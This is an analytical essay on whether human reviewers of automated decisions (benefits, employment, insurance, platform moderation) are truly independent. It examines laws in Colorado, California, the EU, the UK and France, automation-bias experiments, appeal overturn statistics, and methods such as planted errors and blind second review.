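The two harms in this case differ greatly in size. If a lost graduate job costs 20,000 and it costs the university 500 to release a mark and withdraw it later, a pause is worthwhile when the student has more than a 2.4% chance of being cleared. By the university's own account, about one in four referred students was cleared. The university might have had good reason not to award a nursing degree before it finished investigating, because a nurse who had cheated her way through training could harm patients. But it could have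 confirmed the student's other results to employers and left the disputed one blank. This would have protected its standards without announcing a suspicion it had not yet tested.

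## What makes a reviewer independent of the system

A pause and a complete file won't help Joan if the reviewer just repeats the software's answer. To be independent of the system, he must not work for the officer who signed the decision, and he must have the power to change it. He also needs information the software didn't have, a judgment formed without using the same software, and an employer who doesn't punish disagreement.

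### How each condition can fail

*Position* means that the reviewer did not make the first decision and does not work under the person who did. Suppose the officer who stopped Joan's benefit passes the appeal to her own assistant, whose annual appraisal she writes. He finds the receipt for the car and has to tell his boss that she missed it.

Most rules about a reviewer's position address this problem, but they fit automated decisions less well. Joan's officer did little more than sign, and the people with the most to lose from a reversal may be the analyst who set the threshold at 70 and the manager who bought the software. Neither made the first decision, so a rule that excludes only the officer and her subordinates would let the analyst or the manager hear the appeal.

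*Authority* means that the reviewer's finding changes what happens to the person. The exam boards that heard appeals in England in 2020 could check the data and the procedure, but they could not change Leila's grade on the grounds that the model had treated her unfairly. A reviewer also lacks full authority if the agency's computer accepts "upheld" at once but needs a senior manager's approval for "reversed", because the reviewer can then only recommend a reversal.

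*Information* means that the reviewer can look beyond what the software supplied. A reviewer who receives only the score and a one-page summary will probably agree with both, because the receipt is on page 41 of the full file. Even the full file may not be enough if the agency compiled it from the same bank record. The reviewer should be able to ask Joan what the deposit was and, if he doubts her answer, ask the buyer of the car.

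A reviewer who reruns the software on the same data will get 78 again, which shows only that the software is consistent. He therefore has to form his judgment without it. This condition can easily fail without anyone noticing, as it did in Michigan, where investigators looked at cases themselves but often started from the same averaged wages as the computer.

*Incentives* are often the hardest of these conditions to check from outside. Suppose a reviewer has to finish 20 appeals in an eight-hour day. Upholding a decision takes 15 minutes, because the agency provides a standard letter, but reversing one takes 45, because he has to write out his reasons. Upholding all 20 would take five hours, and each reversal adds half an hour, so he has time for at most six reversals. If ten appeals should succeed, he must miss his target, work late or wrongly reject four of them. The target gives him a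 reason to uphold the software's decisions, even though nobody told him to favour them and his manager may not be aware of the effect.

### What the legal standards require

Legal standards cover these conditions unevenly.

| Standard | Position | Authority | Information | Same tool | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's August 2026 draft | Not the first decider or a subordinate, where feasible | Can approve, modify or override | Primary evidence, including the person's own | No automated help with the review | No steering by upper management, no retaliation |
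| US employee health plans | Not the first decider or a subordinate | Decides without deference | Everything the patient submits, and a new medical adviser if the dispute is medical | No rule | In most plans, pay and promotion can't depend on supporting refusals |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 (complaint to the platform) | No rule | The platform must reverse a decision if the complaint is justified | Qualified staff supervise | Not solely automated | No rule |
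| EU Digital Services Act, Article 21 (outside body) | Independent of the platform and its users | Can't bind the platform | Must have relevant expertise | No rule | Pay not linked to the result |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | No rule | The platform must correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights | A reasoned reply in writing | No rule | No rule, though Article 10 protects staff who oversee the software |
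| UK regulator's draft guidance | No rule | Can alter the decision | All the relevant data, and the person's own evidence | No rule | No rule |
| France's bar on fully automated appeal rulings | The same authority may rule | No rule | No rule | Not solely automated | No rule |

The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law came closest to covering all five. It also required the reviewer to know the subject well enough for the seriousness of the case, and to be trained in the information the software considered. The company had to explain the result with reasons specific to the evidence, not the software's general logic, and keep a written justification whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output. This would partly solve the problem of the 20 appeals, because using the standard letter would no longer save time.

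Some of the draft's protections were weaker than they looked. It barred the first decision-maker's subordinates from reviewing her decision, but not her colleagues or her boss. It also banned automated tools from assisting in the review but let the reviewer repair faulty software and rerun the case. The ban presumably meant that software could not help the reviewer reach his conclusion, but the draft did not explain how he could rerun the case without relying on the new result.

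The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that the review had been meaningful. It may well be, but a reviewer who reads everything and correctly upholds the decision has done the same work. A company could also look good under this clause by reversing a few cheap cases and upholding the expensive ones.

Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the Act itself requires a reviewer who can approve, modify or override the decision, so this authority doesn't depend on the draft rules. The draft's position rule, ban on automated help and protection from retaliation are less certain. National Law Review's summary of the rules adopted in November lists cost, feasibility and the availability of qualified staff as reasons that may limit a review, but doesn't mention these three protections. The summary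 is short, so they may still be in the adopted text.

The American rule for employee health plans is much older. Since the early 2000s, the person who decides an appeal must not defer to the first refusal. If the dispute turns on medical judgment, they must consult a health professional who was not involved the first time and doesn't work for anyone who was. The rule works well to stop one doctor from protecting another. But suppose an insurer's first doctor reads a program's prediction that a patient will need 17 days of care, and the appeal doctor then relies on the same prediction. The insurer has met the rule's requirements about the reviewer's position, but the patient hasn't received an independent second opinion.

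Many of these patients can then ask an outside organisation to decide the case afresh, and its decision can bind the plan. Plans that use the federal process normally have to rotate cases among at least three such organisations, so that none of them can win more work by siding with the plan.

The Digital Services Act also has an internal and an external stage. At the internal stage, a platform may use software to handle complaints as long as qualified staff supervise and the decision is not solely automated. Someone who supervises thousands of complaints a day may never read a particular user's complaint. The outside bodies that review disputes at the external stage are much more independent. Their members' pay can't depend on who wins. The platform usually pays the bodies' fees, and the user pays little or nothing. But the platform can ignore the result, and a user who has won must then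 give up or go to court.

Under the Platform Work Directive, a courier who asks for a review could receive an answer from the person who approved her suspension. Article 11 requires the platform to provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the decision, but it doesn't require a new decision-maker. Article 10 deals with incentives more directly than most laws do, by protecting the staff who oversee automated systems from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment for doing that job, which includes overriding the software. Countries could reasonably extend this protection to whoever answers the courier's request.

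In Britain, the ICO concentrates on reviewers' authority, training and information. It doesn't require a reviewer from outside the team that made the decision, or mention targets and careers. It does advise organisations to track how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may mean the system is faulty. Tracking could improve reviewers' incentives if managers respond to frequent changes by checking the software, but it could worsen them if managers decide the reviewers are too generous.

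French law lets public authorities fully automate some decisions about individuals, but not their rulings on administrative appeals. This guarantees that a person takes part at some point, but the appeal may still go to the authority that made the decision. The ban also covers only rulings based *solely* on automated processing, so a clerk who approves 200 rulings an hour might formally satisfy it.

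### California's human-appeal exception

California's privacy rules let people opt out of significant automated decisions before a business makes them. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. The appeal must be easy to use, and the reviewer must consider the information the person appealing sends in.

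Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. If it offers the opt-out and 20% of applicants use it, employees have to decide 200 applications by hand. If it offers an appeal instead, and 10% of the 400 people it refuses use it, employees have to review 40. Most lenders would choose the appeal.

The appeal also helps applicants, because they learn what went wrong before they have to argue. But it comes after the refusal, so the reviewer starts from a case the software has already rejected. The exception covers authority and part of information, but sets no conditions on the reviewer's pay or place in the company. Position matters less than usual here, because the rules apply only if no person was properly involved in the first decision. The reviewer may therefore have no first decision-maker to protect, but may still want to protect the manager who bought the software.

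### From an appeal to corroboration

The July 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) included an appeal to a reasonably independent reviewer. Workers would have had 30 days to appeal after an automated system disciplined them, dismissed them or locked them out of an app, and 15 more days if they first asked for the data. The bill would have required the employer to answer within 14 business days and to choose a reviewer who had played no part in the decision and had the authority, discretion and resources to overturn it. If the worker won, the employer would have had to reinstate them at the same pay and on the same schedule within 21 business days.

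Of the five conditions, this version covered authority and information well. It covered position only in part, since it didn't exclude subordinates from being reviewers. It did not prevent the reviewer from using the same software, and its protection from retaliation applied to the worker but not the reviewer.

The Assembly removed the appeal before the bill passed. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7*, it also removed the worker's rights to correct errors and to sue. The version that the California Legislature sent to the governor in September 2025 still required a human reviewer when an employer relied primarily on software, but the reviewer acted before the dismissal rather than in response to a challenge.

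The bill no longer contained an appeal when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected to what he called "unfocused notification requirements" and to restrictions such as a ban on using customer ratings as the main data. He also wanted to see how well the new privacy rules worked first. The official analysis of the veto still quotes supporters who praise the appeal, so readers could easily think he vetoed one.

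The same senator, Jerry McNerney, tried again with SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It applies from 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person has to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output.

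The wording lets the person corroborate the decision with the data that produced the output *or* with other relevant information. A stricter earlier version described in the California Legislature's *SB 947* required an "independent investigation".

Suppose Dev works in a warehouse where software records every item he scans. It reports that he was idle for 94 minutes on Tuesday and recommends dismissal. His manager finds a 94-minute gap in the scanner log and confirms the output. The log is accurate, but Dev spent the time helping an injured colleague. Because the manager checked only the log, he could honestly corroborate the decision without finding this out. An investigator who had to look beyond the log would probably have asked Dev's supervisor, which could have changed the outcome.

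SB 947 does not give Dev an appeal. The employer has to tell him that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result, and give him the name of someone to contact. He can ask for a description of his data. Earlier versions would have given him a copy of the last 12 months of that data, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The contact has to provide information but doesn't have to reconsider the decision.

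Dev can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who can investigate and order temporary measures to keep things as they were in the meantime. Once it is clear that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. This helps Dev, who can't know what his manager looked at. But the commissioner decides whether the employer followed the law, not whether Dev deserved to lose his job, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

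The National Law Review (2026) criticises this scheme because workers can sue for penalties on the state's behalf but not for lost wages or emotional distress. Those penalties are not enough for a worker who has lost six months' pay.

Dev might have a better chance under the privacy rules, which still apply to businesses they cover. Those rules count a person as involved only if she analyses the output along with any other relevant information. A manager who looks only at the scanner log might therefore satisfy SB 947, while the decision still counts as automated under the privacy rules. Dev could then argue that he was entitled to an opt-out or a human appeal, though the employer would reply that the log was the relevant information.

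One advantage of corroboration over an appeal is that it covers every dismissal in which the employer relies primarily on software, including those of workers who would never have appealed. But checks on that scale are rarely careful, and the person doing them hasn't heard from the worker. An employer could both corroborate dismissals and hear appeals, as the July version of Senate Bill No. 7 would have required.

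### Should the reviewer see the software's output?

The argument for hiding the system's output from a reviewer is that he can't forget it once he has seen it. If he knows that Joan scored 78, he may read the deposit as a sign of fraud when he might otherwise have read it as payment for a car. If the review is meant to provide a second opinion, he should form his own before he sees the system's. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, makes this a practical concern.

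Hiding the output would also make reviewers' work easier to assess. If reviewers agree with the score in 90% of cases without ever seeing it, their agreement is some evidence that the score is sound, at least where they used different evidence. The same rate of agreement is much weaker evidence if all of them saw the score first.

However, Joan may be appealing against the score itself. A reviewer who never sees the score can restore her payment, but he can't report the fault behind the score. He may also restore the payment wrongly if he ignores a flag from the software that correctly identified a second bank account mentioned nowhere else in the file.

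Some rules assume that the reviewer will look at information about the automated decision. The Colorado draft required companies to record what access the reviewer had to the software's inputs, limitations and principal factors, and the ICO wants reviewers to take into account the factors behind the decision. It is also difficult in practice to hide much from the reviewer. Joan's reviewer knows that the agency stopped her payment, because she is appealing that decision, and the officer's note probably contains the words "high risk".

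A sensible compromise is to show the reviewer the output later. Forensic scientists use a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner analyses the evidence from the crime scene and records the findings before seeing the suspect's sample. Joan's reviewer could read the evidence, write down a provisional result, and only then look at the score. If he changed his mind, he would have to explain why.

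This would also show the agency where the software was influencing its reviewers. Suppose reviewers handle 200 appeals and their provisional view favours the appellant in 60. After seeing the output, they change their view in 25 of those cases. A supervisor can read the 25 explanations. If reviewers cite a fact such as the second bank account in most of them, the software is contributing something useful. If they cite only the high score in most of them, they are deferring to the software.

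Writing two conclusions takes longer than writing one, and a reviewer who has written down a first conclusion may become too stubborn to accept a good correction. The method also requires evidence that a person can read. If a productivity score comes from thousands of keystrokes, the reviewer may have no sensible way to reach a provisional view without software. The reviewer could look at the finished work instead, which is arguably what the employer should have cared about.

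### Could a second AI system be the reviewer?

The case for an AI reviewer is strongest where human review is slow. If the last appellant in an agency's queue waits ten months for a human reviewer, an answer from software in ten minutes might do more good even if it were slightly less accurate. Software can also read all 60 pages of a file every time without getting tired, and it has no friendship with the officer who signed the decision and no upcoming appraisal that could influence its review.

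An AI reviewer is subject to the agency's control, although it could seem to meet the conditions on position and incentives better than most employees. The agency chooses the system and can adjust or replace it. If the reviewing system reverses 40% of decisions and the agency then switches to one that reverses 5%, the agency has punished disagreement without dismissing anyone. An AI reviewer would need protection against this, for instance an outside body that selected the system and approved any changes.

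Shared errors are a more serious problem. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 people, and all of them appeal. A second system, built by another company, decides the appeals and gets one case in ten wrong. If its errors are unrelated to the first system's, it will uphold about ten of the refusals. But if 60 of the refusals come from a false record that both systems rely on, it will uphold all 60 and about four of the other 40, so about 64 people will lose. Buying the second system from a different company does little to fix this, because both companies may use the same data broker or train their models on similar records.

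Human reviewers also trust false records, as Robodebt showed. But a person can telephone an employer, notice that an explanation sounds right, or decide that a rule makes no sense in this case. Software can do some of this too and is improving, so the argument that only people can weigh unusual evidence may not last. The argument about responsibility will probably last longer. If a reviewer's mistake costs Joan her flat, she should be able to find out who made it and hold that person or the agency to account.

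People also seem to want a human reviewer. Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, ran a conjoint experiment in which people chose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. The options varied in who reviewed the decision, how the review worked and how long it took, to find out how much each feature mattered to people. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer.

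Those preferences can conflict, since a human review in which people take part is rarely the quickest. They also don't show that human reviewers are more accurate. Participants tended to think a process fair if it seemed likely to favour them, and some may have chosen a human because they expected more sympathy. A human reviewer may also lack independence, as the officer's assistant does.

Current law mostly rules out replacing the human reviewer entirely. A system that rejected appeals by itself would not provide the human intervention that European and British data protection law requires after a solely automated decision. It would also conflict with the French ban, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act and Colorado's August draft.

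A second system could still *grant* appeals without human review. If 1,000 people appeal and the system finds a clear mistake in 300 cases, the agency can restore those payments the same day and leave the other 700 for people to review. Any appeals the system granted wrongly would favour the appellants. That is acceptable for a modest benefit, but not when the appeal would reinstate a courier accused of assault or give someone the last available place on a course.

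The human reviewers of the other 700 cases will know that two systems have ruled against these people, and may trust the software more than before. The agency could mix in some of the 300 successful cases without marking them, so that a reviewer can't assume everyone in the pile has already failed twice. The people in those successful cases would keep their payments whatever the reviewer decided, and the reviewer's answers would help check the second system.

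### What independence costs a small organisation

These conditions are easier to meet for an agency with 400 appeals staff than for a landlord with one assistant. Suppose Ruth owns 40 flats and uses screening software to decide which leases to renew. She makes the decisions, and the only other person in the office works for her, so neither of them meets the condition on position.

There is little good evidence about what a proper reviewer would cost. The estimate most relevant to an appeal right comes from the California analysis of Senate Bill No. 7, which assumed that ten state bodies would each hire two people at about $150,000 each, for a total of $3 million a year. This figure was an illustration rather than a measurement, and it covered staff who would have handled notices and compliance as well as appeals.

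Lawmakers have usually responded with exemptions or flexible wording. The EU's Digital Services Act exempts small platforms from its rules on complaints and outside bodies, generally those with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than 10 million euros. Colorado's draft required an independent reviewer only "whenever feasible" and made a company's size one of seven factors in deciding whether a review was commercially reasonable. But the draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, and it gave housing as its example. Ruth could avoid the review only by showing that it was technically or financially impossible, or that it couldn't change the result.

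This seems a fair balance, because an eviction is no less serious for a tenant whose landlord owns 40 flats instead of 40,000. Small landlords could reply that such duties favour large companies, which can spread one reviewer's salary across thousands of tenants. Both points are better arguments for sharing reviewers than for abolishing reviews.

If Ruth gets three appeals a year and each takes an outside reviewer four hours at 60 dollars an hour, she pays 720 dollars a year. The reviewer might go easy on her to get more work, so a landlords' association could assign cases in rotation, as health plans do with outside reviewers. Two landlords could also review each other's decisions for free, but each might soon start upholding whatever the other decides. The company that sold Ruth the software may offer to handle her appeals, but it would be judging its own product.

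Ruth's one advantage over a large organisation is that she can change any decision without asking anyone. She could also use the software only to collect rent records, then read them herself and talk to the tenant before deciding. With 40 flats, that might take her a few days a year, and tenants would have less to appeal against.

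## Whether reviewers disagree with the system in practice

A reviewer can have a separate manager, full powers and the whole file, and still agree with the software every time. Researchers can test for this in experiments, where they know the right answer and can make the software's advice wrong on purpose. Records of real decisions are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many were wrong.

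### Experiments on automation bias

People who rely too much on software make two kinds of mistake. Joan's reviewer makes an *error of commission* if he upholds the decision because her score was 78. He makes an *error of omission* if he misses that the agency also counted another woman's wages as Joan's income, because the software flagged only the deposit.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated what percentage of the cells in tissue samples were tumour cells. They gave their own estimate, then saw one from an AI system and could revise theirs. The AI's estimate led experts to move theirs across a 25% threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. The change corrected an error in 29 of these and introduced one in the other 38.

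The researchers divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. The 560 include every case in which the software was right or agreed with the expert, but someone appealing against a wrong output needs to know how often people follow wrong outputs. If the software had contradicted a correct expert 76 times, the experts would have deferred to it in half of those cases, and the reported rate would still be 7%.

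Time pressure did not make the experts defer to the system more often, though it seemed to make their errors larger. The researchers used only descriptive statistics here because the sample was too small for more.

Effort may matter more than time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotating data checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. An appeals officer is in a similar position if reversing a decision takes more work than upholding it.

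Experience doesn't seem to protect reviewers much from being misled by an AI system's mistakes. In one study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were. The study is described in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions.

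The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the other nine recruited paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. This is mildly encouraging, because an appeals officer is a specialist doing her own job, but she also has a reason to hurry if she has a daily target to meet.

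Researchers have had some success in reducing the bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about language models that check code for security flaws, summarises the research on people. They rely less on the software's recommendation when asked to decide before seeing it. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

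For Joan's reviewer, "deposit of 2,400 on 14 March, page 12" is a useful explanation because he can check the deposit on page 12. "Unusual pattern of deposits" may sound convincing, but it doesn't tell him what to check. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand.

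The older results may not carry over to language models, because the pathology software produced an estimate, whereas a language model can also write a fluent paragraph in support of any estimate. *Trusting the Tool* mentions recent work in which people who had fluent help from language models felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. A reviewer who feels he understands a case after reading the model's explanation has little reason to open the file.

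All these experiments tested people making a first decision. In an appeal, the reviewer hears from someone who insists that the output is wrong and may enclose a receipt, which makes an error much easier to see. But disagreeing is also harder, because the reviewer has to contradict the colleague who signed the decision as well as the program. Researchers would have to run the same kind of experiment on appeals to find out which effect is larger.

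### Job centres in Poland and police in Spain

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they could get. Advisers could change the category, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared questions from higher authorities.

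An adviser in such an office may never change a category and still think that many of them are wrong. Poland gave up the profiling in 2019 after its Constitutional Tribunal objected that the rules for it were not in a statute, so the advisers' lack of freedom was not the reason it ended.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The interior ministry introduced a revised version in January 2025, so this figure applies to the older one.

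The 95% agreement rate does not prove that the officers were rubber-stamping, because very different kinds of behaviour could produce it. Suppose the software assesses 100 women and underestimates the danger to ten of them, and officers depart from its assessment five times. If all five departures concern women in that group of ten, the officers have halved the number of dangerous mistakes. If all five concern the other 90, the officers have caught none of the underestimates and added five mistakes of their own.

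The officers' incentives still make it plausible that they defer to the software. An officer who rates the risk lower than the software did will have a lot to explain if the woman is attacked, while one who followed the software can cite its rating. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right.

### Medicare Advantage appeals

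Far more data exist on appeals against American health insurers, particularly in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run. The figures include all refusals, whether or not software was involved, so a reversal shows that the insurer changed its decision but not necessarily that a person disagreed with a program.

The most complete figures are in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. In 2024, insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of those at least in part. That comes to about 380,000 reversals, compared with 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed.

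The latest rate is lower, at 67% for 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). It ranges from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to over 90% at Centene. The new figure covers only the largest companies and leaves out urgent requests, so the drop is not evidence that insurers have become stricter. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so the 67% is reported without the share of patients who appealed.

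These are all internal reviews, in which the insurer reconsiders its own refusal. The overturn rates are high, but the figures for care after a hospital stay make it hard to believe that the insurers' own staff are unusually independent. A high overturn rate therefore seems to be poor evidence of independence. The table gives the inspector general's results as reported in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

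| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |

The same industry reversed nearly all of its refusals for nursing facilities but only about a third for long-term care hospitals. Reviewers' willingness to disagree is unlikely to vary enough between the two to explain this gap. Money may explain part of it, since an average stay in traditional Medicare costs $16,000 in a nursing facility and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital. The first refusals may also have been less sound in some categories. Or more of the requests may have lacked a document that the doctor later sent, in which case approving them doesn't show that the reviewer disagreed with the first decision.

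The share of appeals that succeed also varies greatly between insurers. For inpatient rehabilitation, it ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*. For nursing facilities, UnitedHealth had the highest rate, reversing 99.7% of its appealed refusals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. HHS OIG found that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed refusals issued by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth company that developed nH Predict. Those refusals concerned admission to a facility, whereas the lawsuit over nH Predict is about how long patients could stay.

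A company that concedes 997 of every 1,000 appeals is probably not weighing each case. KFF suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to concede those it gets. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 people admission to a nursing facility, 180 appeal and 171 win. The insurer has conceded almost every appeal, but 829 of its refusals still stand.

An insurer that concedes an appeal also avoids outside review. A Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds its own refusal must automatically send the file to an independent review entity, according to *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The entity has 72 hours to decide urgent cases and 30 days to decide other requests for future care. If it overrules the insurer, the decision counts against the plan in Medicare's public star ratings.

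The outside body rarely overturns a refusal. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments*, the body received 165,000 appeals in 2022 and overturned 3.0% of the refusals, down from 7.1% in 2016. Those appeals include payment disputes as well as disputes about advance approval, so they aren't exactly comparable with KFF's figures on internal appeals. Still, insurers overturned more than 80% of the refusals appealed to them in 2022.

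The outside reviewer sees only cases that an insurer has refused twice, so its lower overturn rate does not show that it is less independent than the insurers' employees. Suppose 100 people appeal and 82 of the refusals are wrong. The insurer reverses 81 of those and sends the remaining 19 cases on. An outside reviewer who makes no mistakes will then overturn one refusal in 19, or about 5%. A lazy reviewer who almost always sides with the insurer might produce the same figure.

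Outside review may work mainly by leading insurers to overturn more of their own refusals on appeal. In 2025, insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces. Refusals that the insurer upholds go to an outside reviewer automatically in Medicare Advantage, but not in the other two programs. HHS OIG has suggested that the prospect of automatic outside review makes insurers more careful when they first consider an appeal. The comparison is only suggestive, because the patients and treatments also differ. But if the explanation is right, an outside reviewer whom insurers take seriously will have few refusals left to overturn.

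### Platform disputes in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced similar figures for decisions about posts and accounts. These also mix automated decisions with human ones.

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged internally over two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate may be rising. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a post on his personal site, Maynard calculates from platforms' reports that the largest platforms at least partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. A few companies account for most of those complaints, so a change at one of them could shift the overall rate.

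Very few of these complaints reach an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the nine certified bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It received about 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and platforms decided thousands of internal complaints for each of those disputes.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives an overturn rate of 59% for cases in which reviewers could see the disputed post. The rate was 52% for posts that a platform had removed and 63% for posts that someone wanted removed. In 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions (72%), the platform sent nothing, and the user usually won by default. Including these defaults would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but nobody had examined the platform's reasons in most of those cases.

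People who had lost their accounts were the worst off. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but by the end of the year the reviewers had received the content and made a decision in fewer than 150. The reviewers sided with the user in about 35% of those decisions. In some cases the platforms said they could not find the post, and in others they sent only the text of the user's profile.

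Even the 59% is hard to interpret, because the platforms decide which files to send. If a platform mostly sends files in which it expects to win, the true rate of bad decisions is higher. If it mostly sends files that are easy to find, the true rate could be higher or lower.

User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, reports higher figures than Appeals Centre Europe. Eder, Russo and colleagues write in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights rejected the platform's decision in 84.4% of concluded proceedings and in 72.1% of those in which it could review the substance. Some of them work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in showing that the system is useful, but they openly report how often platforms ignore the results. TikTok ended up handling the disputed content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90%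 of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok and in under 7% at Meta.

The reviewers were equally independent of both companies. A Facebook user whose reviewer agreed with her was nevertheless unlikely to see her post again.

### Why an overturn rate does not measure independence

Suppose two agencies each receive 1,000 appeals. At Agency A, 40% of the appealed decisions are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors. At Agency B, 20% are wrong, and reviewers catch 95% of the errors. Reviewers at both agencies also overturn 5% of the correct decisions.

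| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed decisions that are wrong | 400 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions that reviewers overturn | 200 | 190 |
| Correct decisions that reviewers overturn | 30 | 40 |
| Overturn rate | 23% | 23% |
| People left with a wrong decision | 200 | 10 |

Agency A leaves 20 times as many people with a wrong decision as the other agency does, although the two appeal systems look equally good if you compare only their overturn rates.

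The reason is that the rate combines three quantities. If *e* is the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct decisions they overturn by mistake, then

overturn rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

If an agency publishes only an overturn rate of 23%, outsiders cannot work out what share of the appealed decisions were wrong, what share of those errors reviewers caught, or what share of correct decisions they overturned. Even if outsiders knew that reviewers overturned 5% of correct decisions, the error rate among appealed decisions could be anywhere from 19%, if reviewers caught every error, to 100%, if they caught 23% of them. A reviewer who overturned 23 of every 100 decisions at random would have the same overturn rate without being influenced by the software at all.

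Very high overturn rates are more informative. If reviewers rarely overturn correct decisions, a rate of 95% is possible only if about 95% of the appealed decisions were wrong. Otherwise, the reviewers must be overturning decisions they think were correct. Either explanation would be a reason to look closely at the first decisions in American nursing-facility cases, but would not show that the reviewers are independent.

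A regulator can use overturn rates as a warning sign, for instance if one office's rate suddenly doubles. Overturn rates become misleading when organisations use them as a target or as proof of good faith.

### Planted errors

Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires knowing where the errors are, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. A manager could take closed cases in which the right answer is certain, change the names, attach a wrong score to some of them and slip them into the reviewers' queue.

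Suppose she plants 40 cases with a wrong decision and 40 with a correct one, and reviewers overturn 30 of the wrong decisions and two of the correct ones. She now knows that *c* is about 75% and *f* about 5%. She needs both estimates, along with the overturn rate for real appeals, to solve the equation. If that rate is 23%, about 26% of the appealed decisions are wrong, and about 64 of every 1,000 people who appeal lose when they should win.

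Her figures are rough. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 60% to 87%. The planted cases have to resemble real mistakes, because if every one contains an obvious car sale, reviewers will learn to look for car sales. She also has to remove the planted cases before the agency pays or refuses anyone based on them.

Airports already do something like this. Threat Image Projection software adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags at unpredictable moments. The screener finds out at once whether he caught the item, and his employer gets a record. The EDPS recommends the idea for people who oversee automated decisions, mainly because it keeps them alert when real errors are rare. But Joan's reviewer has to read a file rather than look for one kind of thing in a picture, so an agency would need its own results before claiming the same benefit.

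Experiments on automation bias also use planted errors. The researchers chose the wrong suggestions that the 27 radiologists saw. An agency could use the same design to test its own staff on its own kind of case, which would also fill the gap left by experiments that test only first decisions.

### A blind second review

Another method is to give a sample of decided appeals to a second reviewer, who sees the evidence but not the score, the officer's note or the first reviewer's conclusion. The EDPS calls this the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle" and considers it suitable for fields such as medical diagnosis. The sequential form, in which the second person checks the first one's answer, is more common in offices, but the first answer can influence the second.

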